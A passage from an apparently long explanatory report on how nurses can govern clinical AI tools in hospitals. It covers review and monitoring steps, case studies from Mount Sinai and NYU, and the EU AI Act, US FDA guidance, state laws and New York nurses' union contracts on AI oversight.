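8. **Monitoring.** Is the tool still helping after six months and two software updates? The hospital tracks alerts, overrides, missed cases and added time.
9. **Incident report.** Can a nurse report the tool without taking the blame? When a patient with a low score falls, the report must record the score as it stood at the time, because it may have changed an hour later. *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework*, a 2026 review with a proposed framework, calls for a way to report malfunctions and override wrong advice without fear of professional consequences. The number of days until the nurse gets an answer is a good measure of whether the system works.
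10. **Withdrawal.** Who can switch the tool off, and what will nurses use instead? If they stopped completing the Morse scale a year ago, some new nurses will never have used it here. The hospital should measure the time from the decision to stop until the score disappears from every screen.

NYU's committee has encountered the problem in step 3. Elizabeth Douglas, a senior director of nursing, says in the podcast that the model predicted falls as well as the Morse scale or better, but "casts a really wide net". The committee planned to take the model to the hospital's falls group and clinical nurses, and to see whether the hospital could adapt it to identify the patients at highest risk.

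*NAVIGATE-AI* also recommends tracking overrides, near-misses and signs of alert fatigue after launch. None of these figures means much alone.

| Measure | When to investigate | How the figure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per nurse per shift | A sudden change in either direction | A fall in alerts is welcome unless a data feed has failed |
| Override rate and reasons | Close to 0% or close to 100% | A rate near 0% fits an excellent tool, but also nurses who have stopped checking |
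| Missed cases | Falls among patients with low scores | Nurses may have checked these patients less because of the score |
| Time added | Above the limit set at approval | An average can hide nights when two nurses cover the whole ward |

If a nurse prevents a fall after an alert, the alert looks like a false alarm in the records. The hospital therefore also needs the total number of falls, preferably compared with wards that do not yet have the tool. It should also record how much patients walk, because a ward can reduce falls by keeping people in bed, where they lose strength.

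A program that drafts patient leaflets would not need all ten steps. Some tools never enter the cycle because nurses use them without asking anyone. Wolters Kluwer's *Shadow AI Nursing Governance Insight Brief* warns that unauthorised tools are already part of clinical work and reports that only 9% of providers have been involved in developing AI policy. Wolters Kluwer sells approved alternatives, so it has a reason to stress the danger. The gap is still real, because a purchasing committee cannot reject a free chatbot on a nurse's phone. The committee can ask why nurses want the chatbot and offer a tested tool that does the same job.

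### What hospitals have done

Mount Sinai in New York has the best-documented AI tool that began with a nurse's question. Robbie Freeman, a former bedside nurse and now chief digital transformation officer, told Scientific American that anyone in the organisation can submit an idea. Maria "Vickee" Sevillano, a wound care nurse, attended an online talk about AI in 2022 and asked Freeman whether software could predict pressure injuries (bedsores).

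Data scientists shadowed the hospital's nurses and, with Sevillano, identified more than 300 pieces of clinical data that could indicate risk. Mount Sinai says Sevillano then validated the model every day for four months on two pilot units. After adjustments, the team extended it to five more units and later to 15 in all. She trained the staff unit by unit. According to Mount Sinai's *Nursing and AI Team Up Against Pressure Wounds*, the data scientists still learn from nurses what works and retrain the model.

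The hospital reports a 9% increase in patients discharged without pressure injuries compared with before the pilot, and says the model was 50% more accurate than the Braden score. Both figures are hard to interpret. If the 9% refers to the share of patients, at most about 92% left without an injury before the pilot, because a 9% rise from any higher share would exceed 100%. At least 8% would therefore have had an injury at discharge, so the pilot units may have treated unusually frail patients, or the count may include injuries that patients arrived with. If the 9% refers to the number of patients, it could have risen simply because the units were busier. If accuracy means the share of correct predictions, the Braden score was right at most two thirds of the time.

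Mount Sinai also had no comparison group. A wound care specialist who visits two wards every day for four months may well prevent some bedsores without any software. Separating her effect from the model's would have required similar wards that got the visits but not the predictions.

Sevillano proposed the tool, helped to design it, validated it and taught colleagues to use it. Freeman attributes the high rate of use partly to Sevillano's enthusiasm. That enthusiasm also makes her the wrong person to decide alone whether the hospital should keep the tool, and the same would be true of a doctor or vendor in her position.

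Letting nurses contribute ideas does not give them a way to stop a tool. Mount Sinai's nurses also helped design its fall-prediction work, and its *Nursing and AI Augmented Intelligence* describes front-line nurses joining such projects "from day one". Yet a Mount Sinai nurse took concerns about Sofiya, the agent that calls heart patients, to the New York City Council. Nancy Hagans, president of the New York State Nurses Association, told Scientific American that hospitals sometimes bypass the safeguards that once governed new medical technology.

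Shah, at Stanford, now advises asking nurses before doctors and believing the nurse if the two disagree. This is sensible advice for questions about what happens on a ward but poor advice for questions about statistics, since nurses can misjudge a model as easily as anyone else. Shah gave no figures on whether adding nurses to the team improved its tools.

Published accounts from outside the United States cover the tools in more detail than their governance. The Taipei hospitals set a good example when they stopped using their handover model for vital signs but kept its other functions. However, the project team made that decision, and a team that has built a tool may be slower to stop it than an independent council. *NAIL-G* (Ibrahim, Shahrour and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for nursing AI literacy and governance from researchers in Egypt, Jordan, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi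 Arabia. The framework is conceptual, so the paper does not show how a hospital in those countries has used it.

### Objections to nurse leadership

**Bedside nurses have little time for committee work.** NYU's committee meets by video every other Friday from three to four. Douglas says it would be "amazing" to have more clinical nurses, but a nurse with patients cannot leave for an hour during a day shift. *Bridging the governance gap in health artificial intelligence*, a 2026 commentary, recommends protected time but mentions only nurse leaders, not bedside staff. Giving two staff nurses four protected hours a month each would take 96 hours a year. That is a small commitment for a hospital about to buy a tool like the one in the fall-risk example, where hourly checks would take the same number of hours on a single ward in ten days.

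La Rosa and colleagues say nurses need training before they can take a meaningful part in governance. Some of the work is technical. For example, few people would think to compare the fall-risk tool with the Morse scale at the same number of flags unless someone had taught them to. Nurses also don't usually lead the research. According to the Academy, they led 29.7% (about 110) of 370 projects on AI and nursing that the US National Institutes of Health funded between 2013 and 2023.

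Hospitals are already using these tools, and waiting for a trained workforce would leave the decisions with the people who make them now. Sevillano worked with a data scientist rather than building a model herself, and each knew things the other did not. The 2026 commentary also recommends giving nurses access to a model's inputs and outputs, without which even an expert could not check a vendor's claims.

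Dedicated AI nursing roles vary considerably, but they can supply some of the missing expertise. A chief nursing informatics officer such as Wellbaum is senior enough to argue with executives. At NYU, the informatics nurse Deborah Jacques studies how staff use a new system and takes their complaints to the developers. Lee combines work as a clinical nurse at UCLA with a temporary post in practice innovation. A job like his may be the most useful for spotting over-reliance, because the person who reads the override data also knows what the shift was like. The risk is that a hospital appoints one nurse to an AI role and stops consulting the others.

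The Florida State participants had seen new AI committees duplicate the work of existing ones. They warned that new committees either do this or get bypassed, unless a charter defines how they connect to the existing ones. In HealthLeaders, Schwamm, who chairs one health system's AI advisory committee, also argues against parallel structures. About 15% of the system's digital health applications openly used AI at the time, and Schwamm expected that this could reach 60% within a year. A separate process for AI makes less sense when most software contains it.

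That is a good argument against a nursing committee that reviews everything, but a weaker one against a committee that decides only what nurses know best, such as whether a tool passes the bedside test and whether the ward can take on the work. The central committee can keep handling privacy, security and price. Hospitals could also give the nursing decisions to an existing falls or sepsis group. NYU plans to have such a group advise on its fall-risk model.

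**Nurses' seats on AI governance committees may be symbolic.** A nurse can attend every meeting without changing any decisions. One check is to count the tools that nurses have rejected, delayed or altered in the past two years. If there are none, either every tool was excellent or the nurses had no real power. Some nurses have sought that power outside the committee. TechTarget reports that nurses at Northwell South Shore University Hospital in New York won a contractual right to review AI before the hospital introduces it.

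Committee seats can also go to people who already favour the technology. Douglas says nurse leaders must be early adopters, so that staff can see that a tool is "ok and it's safe". A unit manager at NYU used weekly contests to encourage nurses to use the hospital's voice documentation tool. Contests may help staff learn the software, but a manager who runs them is badly placed to hear that the tool should be withdrawn. The wider profession also has ties to vendors. The American Nurses Foundation awards small grants for nurse-led AI projects in partnership with Hippocratic AI, a company that sells AI agents, and the company's chief nursing officer took part in the Florida State summit. Working with a vendor can improve its product, but a committee that decides whether to buy the product needs members without such ties.

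Small hospitals have nobody to govern clinical AI. A rural hospital with ten inpatients would expect about 11 falls a year at the rate used above, which is too few to validate a fall-risk tool on its own patients even if it employed a statistician. Lee hopes that CHAI's playbooks will help such hospitals, which may be unable to develop a framework from scratch, but the playbooks would not give them enough data for validation.

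Small hospitals could pool their records or rely on validation by a larger hospital with similar patients. They should then do the simple steps themselves. Running eight simulated cases with the nurses on duty takes an afternoon, and the right to switch a tool off adds no extra cost if it is in the contract from the start. A nurse who knows all ten patients in a small hospital may also notice a bad score sooner than a committee in a hospital with 300.

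### Whether it improves care

No study appears to have compared patients' outcomes in hospitals with and without nurse-led governance. The nearest thing to evidence may be the CONCERN trial. Kerry O'Brien, who started NYU's committee, mentions the trial's lower death rate in the podcast. But the trial tested a tool built on nurses' observations, so it cannot show what difference a nursing council makes.

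Mount Sinai's bedsore figures cover one tool and have no comparison group, and neither UCLA nor NYU reports patient outcomes from its nursing group. The case for giving nurses power therefore rests on their knowledge of details such as how long a check takes and why a colleague overrode an alert. A hospital that does not ask them will approve tools without that information, but nurses need only an advisory role to provide it. The case for also letting them stop a tool depends on the judgment that executives who have paid for software would otherwise be too slow to abandon it, which is plausible but untested.

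A large health system could test nurse-led governance by giving nursing councils in a randomly chosen half of its hospitals the final say over alert thresholds and the withdrawal of tools. After a year or two, it would compare the two groups of hospitals on missed cases, alerts per shift and harm to patients. It would also have to follow up the tools that the councils rejected, because patients could die if a council turned down a tool like CONCERN to avoid extra work.

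## What laws, accreditors and union contracts require

A nursing council that can stop an AI tool usually gets that power from its hospital, which can revoke it. A hospital can't set aside a law or a union contract as easily. As of December 2026, however, several rules on clinical AI are voluntary or not yet in effect, and most of the binding ones apply to software companies and employers.

| Instrument | Who must act | Status | Enforcement |
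|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 4 (AI literacy) | Companies that supply AI and organisations that use it | In force since February 2025, with weaker wording since July 2026 | Penalties under national rules |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (human oversight) | Companies that supply high-risk AI | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 | Fines |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 (duties of users) | Hospitals and other organisations that use high-risk AI | Starts on the same dates | Fines, though each country decides how far they apply to public bodies |
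| US guidance on decision support | Software companies | Current since January 2026; not binding, but it interprets a binding law | Action against companies that sell unauthorised devices |
| US transparency rule for health records | Developers of certified record software | Applied from January 2025; the government proposed removing it that December | Loss of certification |
| Oregon and California title laws | Companies and others that present AI as a nurse | Both passed in 2025 | State authorities, including licensing boards |
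| Lieutenant governors' resolution | Nobody | Adopted in July 2025, lapses in 2028 | None |
| Joint Commission guidance on AI | Nobody | Voluntary since September 2025 | None |
| New York nurses' contracts | Three hospital systems | Three-year contracts from February 2026 | Usually a grievance, then arbitration |

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act places duties on *providers*, usually the companies that develop AI systems, and on *deployers*, the organisations that use them. A hospital that buys an early-warning tool is a deployer, but the nurse who reads the score is neither a provider nor a deployer.

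Only Article 4 already applies. From February 2025, it required hospitals to do their best to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this duty on 27 July 2026. Hospitals must now take measures to "support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. EU lawmakers argued that the stricter duty was a burden, particularly for smaller organisations. A hospital could now probably comply by offering a suitable course without testing whether its nurses can reject a misleading score.

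Article 14 is unusual among laws because it names automation bias. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a company must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to:

- understand its capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
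- stop it safely

Lyell and colleagues' experiment with medical students showed that awareness alone is a weak defence against automation bias. A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A vendor can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital decides how many patients each nurse has and what happens to a nurse who ignores an alert.

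The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the hospital's own duties. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months, which would help a nurse prove what the score was when she made a decision. If the hospital has reason to think the system is dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend its use and alert the company and the authorities. It must inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work, but Article 26 does not require their consent.

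These articles would protect a bedside nurse's override only if the hospital assigned bedside nurses to oversee the tool. If Adam Hart, who refused to give fluid to the dialysis patient in Nevada, had worked in an EU hospital in 2029 with a sepsis tool classed as high-risk, the vendor would have had to make it possible to disregard the flag. The hospital would have had to give the person overseeing the tool the authority to do so. But Article 26 lets hospitals organise their own staff, so that person could have been a doctor in another room, and the charge nurse could still have told Hart to start the fluid.

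### Which hospital tools the Act covers, and when

Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need an outside body's assessment, as much clinical software does. Systems that triage emergency patients are listed separately in the Act as high-risk. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, as described in Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), this would cover software that only ranks patients in an emergency department, even if it makes no clinical assessment and a clinician reviews its output. Appointment software and transcription of emergency calls would fall outside the triage category.

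Some tools used to manage nurses are high-risk too. The Act lists AI that evaluates workers' performance or allocates tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits, which could include some scheduling software. Since February 2025, it has also banned most AI that infers workers' emotions, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. A European hospital that scored the empathy in nurses' voices, as Kaiser Permanente did in its 2024 test, might break this ban.

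The Digital Omnibus delayed Articles 14 and 26 without changing them. They now apply to emergency triage and the other listed uses from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to medical devices from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. EU lawmakers attributed the delay mainly to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities.

Many tools could stay exempt for longer. If a company lawfully sells one copy of an early-warning tool in June 2028, it can keep selling the same design after August without meeting the high-risk requirements, and its customers will not have the duties in Article 26. The exemption ends if the company significantly changes the design. Retraining a model on data from new patients could therefore end the exemption, if it counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design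 has not changed, and this deadline may cover some publicly run hospitals.

For medical devices, the duties might never take effect in their present form. Where device law already provides equal protection, the Omnibus allows the Commission to limit Article 14, but not Article 26. A separate Commission proposal goes further. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, it would remove devices from the direct scope of the high-risk requirements unless the Commission later applied specific ones to them. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee has largely kept the proposal, but the reform is not yet law.

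Once Article 26 applies, a hospital that breaches it could be fined. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* gives the maximum fine for breaching most such duties as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A nurse who complained about a tool would still depend on a regulator to investigate, which would not help her during the shift.

### Federal rules in the United States

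The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision support as a medical device and leaves the rest alone. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software is exempt if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not process medical images or signals from a sensor or laboratory device.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's chart.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about care.
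4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not have to rely primarily on the software.

The BioButton would fail the first condition because it collects signals from the patient's body. A tool that advises patients directly would fail the third, though it might be unregulated for other reasons.

The FDA revised its interpretation of these conditions on 6 January 2026, replacing its 2022 guidance, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). Lawyers' accounts of the change seem to conflict. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* says the FDA widened the exemption by removing a discussion of automation bias and urgent decisions. AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* says that software for urgent decisions is still a device and that the FDA still warns of automation bias, especially when time is short.

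According to an article in the National Law Review, the FDA deleted most of the language under the third condition that automatically classified software for urgent decisions as a device, but left it in at least one place, perhaps by oversight. The FDA then added to the fourth condition that it would consider both the urgency of the decision and the level of automation. Urgency is therefore now mainly a reason to doubt that a clinician can review the recommendation properly. A sepsis alert calling for treatment within minutes probably still counts as a device, but a company can now more easily argue that it does not.

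The fourth condition is also a weaker safeguard than it appears. The Ohio State experiment suggests that a tool could let nurses review the basis for its advice, qualify for the exemption and still cause automation bias. According to Scientific American, AI has no single gatekeeper, as drugs do, so hospitals often must validate tools themselves. A nurse's screen is unlikely to show whether anyone outside the hospital has tested the score.

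A second federal rule was supposed to help hospitals with that work. From January 2025, developers of certified health-record software had to give users 31 pieces of information about the predictive tools they supplied, including the intended use, known limits, training data and test results. The rule did not require the tools to be accurate. The information could help a nursing committee ask a vendor better questions, but a nurse with six patients would seldom have time to read it. In December 2025, the US health department proposed removing the requirement, calling it a regulatory burden. Hospitals that want this information should therefore require it in their vendor contracts.

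### State laws on titles and overrides

States regulate nursing, and some have begun to restrict who or what can be called a nurse. A 2025 Oregon law bars nonhuman entities, including AI agents, from using titles such as "registered nurse". A broader California law, in force since January 2026, forbids companies from using words in an AI product or its advertising that imply a licensed professional is giving the advice. Professional licensing boards can enforce it.

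These laws help patients understand who is speaking to them, but they don't restrict what the software may do. A company could rename an "AI nurse" a "care assistant" and leave the software's instructions to patients unchanged. Appearance may be harder to regulate than words. Mount Sinai's promotional cutouts depict Sofiya, the agent that phones heart patients in New York, as a woman in scrubs. A law that covers only titles would not clearly prohibit that picture if the hospital never used the word "nurse".

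According to Peacher and Brown's *2025 State Legislation End of Session Report* (2025), the American Nurses Association tracked close to 1,000 state bills that year, and more than 150 became law. Those totals cover every nursing issue, including workplace violence and faculty shortages, so they do not show how many of the new laws concern AI.

Protection for nurses who override AI is less developed. They have no general federal right to do so, and the protection that California lawmakers considered in 2026 would have been new. Older laws sometimes offer partial protection. In Texas, an employer may not punish a nurse for refusing to do something that would violate the state's nursing rules, provided she gives that reason when she refuses. The law applies whether the unsafe instruction came from a doctor, a protocol or an alert, so it does not need to mention AI. A Texas nurse in Hart's position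 could have invoked it, although she might later have had to prove that giving the fluid would have broken a rule. California also bars retaliation against health workers who report unsafe care, which would more clearly protect a nurse who complained about a tool than one who ignored its output.

On 17 July 2025, the National Lieutenant Governors Association (NLGA), whose members are the second-ranking officials of US states and territories, adopted a resolution on AI in nursing proposed by the American Nurses Association. The resolution encourages the ethical use of AI in nursing and supports training in its safe and effective use. The preamble describes human nurse oversight as essential, but neither of the two operative clauses includes a request that states require it. The resolution will lapse at the association's 2028 annual meeting, according to the NLGA's list of resolutions. Nurses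 can't use it to challenge their employers, though a state nurses association might cite it when asking a legislator to sponsor a bill.

### What accreditors and nursing regulators expect

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on responsible AI with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. It advises hospitals to set up formal governance, test tools locally, monitor them after launch, train staff for their roles and report AI safety events confidentially. A hospital that follows this advice should be able to tell its nurses where to report an inaccurate AI score and who will investigate it.

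The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital can ignore it without losing its accreditation. The two organisations also planned a voluntary certification. Local testing could have a much greater effect if the Joint Commission made it an accreditation standard, because inspectors could ask to see the results and talk to the nurses who use the tool. Small hospitals would then need help to comply.

Nursing regulators, by contrast, set rules that apply to the nurse personally. In Australia, the Australian Health Practitioner Regulation Agency and the national boards, including the Nursing and Midwifery Board, have published guidance on AI for all registered practitioners. They expect nurses to understand an AI tool's intended use and limits, apply their own judgment to its output, and remain responsible for the care they give, even if the country's device regulator has approved the tool. The guidance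 explains existing professional duties, which the boards can enforce through their usual disciplinary procedures.

The Code of the UK's Nursing and Midwifery Council, as updated in 2018, requires nurses to act without delay if they believe patient safety is at risk, a general rule that also applies when they use AI. A nurse who believes a sepsis protocol will harm her patient cannot meet that duty by pointing to the AI alert that prompted it. In the United States, each state has its own nursing board, and rules on refusing an instruction may differ between states. Members of the American Nurses Association have supported developing guidelines on the ethical and legal aspects of AI, but these would not bind the state boards.

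A nurse in the EU can already face questions under her country's professional rules about a decision she made with AI. But her hospital's duty under Article 26 to give the people who oversee an AI tool enough training and authority will not begin until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, her authority to act on her own judgment depends on national employment law, her hospital's policies or a collective agreement.

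### Union contracts and the New York strike

At UC Davis Health, the nurses' union contract allowed Melissa Beebe, a representative of the California Nurses Association, to request a formal discussion with managers before the BioButton rollout. Nurses got the meeting, but the hospital kept the authority to start or stop the pilot and went ahead with it.

A union's right to discuss technology would be more useful if the contract also required managers to bring evidence to the meeting. For an early-warning tool, that evidence could include the false-alert rate, the expected number of alerts per shift, the required response time and the results of a local test. The contract could also delay the launch until the hospital had answered the union's questions in writing.

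National Nurses United, with which the California association is affiliated, wants much more. It argues that developers and employers should have to prove AI is safe and effective before using it on patients, nurses should be free to act on their professional judgment, and unions should bargain over the technology. Requiring proof first would have delayed Epic's original sepsis model, which performed poorly in outside evaluations. It could also have delayed CONCERN, whose randomised trial found fewer deaths, unless the rule exempted such trials.

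Almost 15,000 nurses at NewYork-Presbyterian, Mount Sinai and Montefiore in New York City went on strike on 12 January 2026, in the largest recent test of bargaining over AI. The Lamp, an Australian nursing union's magazine, lists AI among their demands, along with pay, staffing and security. About 10,500 nurses at Mount Sinai and Montefiore ratified three-year contracts on 11 February, according to Fortune (2026). Nurses at NewYork-Presbyterian rejected a first deal and approved another on 21 February, after 41 days on strike.

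The settlements included AI safeguards for the first time, but descriptions of them differ. Good Morning America (2026) describes them as protecting employees against AI, while HealthDay reports that the union described them as limits on how AI can be used in hospital care. A clause protecting employees might only prevent a hospital from replacing nurses with software, while a limit on AI in patient care might let a nurse disregard a sepsis alert. The exact wording will also determine whether nurses at Mount Sinai can use the contract to challenge Sofiya's calls.

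Even a strong AI clause would not show that nurses can win a strike over AI alone. Staffing and safety were the central issues, and the same contracts raised pay by more than 12% over three years. The nurses may have secured the AI terms partly because hospitals found them cheaper than hiring more staff.

The hospitals said less about the technology in public. Newsday (2026) attributes its description of the AI safeguards to the union and quotes NewYork-Presbyterian as saying the contract "reflects our respect for our nurses". Elsewhere, hospitals have defended their use of AI by saying that clinicians still make the decisions and managers test and monitor the tools. Hospitals also have a practical reason to resist detailed contract terms. A three-year contract may outlast several versions of a model, and a long dispute could deny patients the benefit of a useful warning. These are good reasons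 to keep alert thresholds out of a contract, but weaker reasons to leave out requirements for notice, evidence and a way to stop a tool.

### Bargaining compared with professional governance

Union bargaining and nursing councils give nurses different kinds of power. If a fall-risk tool flags too many patients, a council with authority over the threshold could change it within weeks, but it would probably have no money to hire staff for the extra checks. A union can bargain for those staff and go to an arbitrator if the employer breaks its promise, but that may take months, and the arbitrator may know far more about contracts than about sensitivity and specificity.

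Councils can also include nurses who have no union, which is most nurses in the United States, but managers can often overrule or dissolve a council. Labour law also bars private US hospitals from dominating an organisation that negotiates with them over working conditions on employees' behalf. A hospital therefore takes a legal risk if it uses a council it controls to settle workloads or how software scores nurses' performance.

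The EU's AI Act requires hospitals only to inform workers, but Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes a provision that allows collective agreements more favourable to workers. In many German workplaces, an elected works council must already agree before the employer introduces technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. This veto covers surveillance of staff more clearly than a tool's errors about patients.

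A US contract could combine the two approaches by letting a nursing council suspend a tool after examining the clinical evidence, and letting the union go to arbitration if managers ignored the council's decision. To keep nurses from blocking a tool only because it creates work, the contract could require the council to publish its reasons and review the suspension within 30 days.
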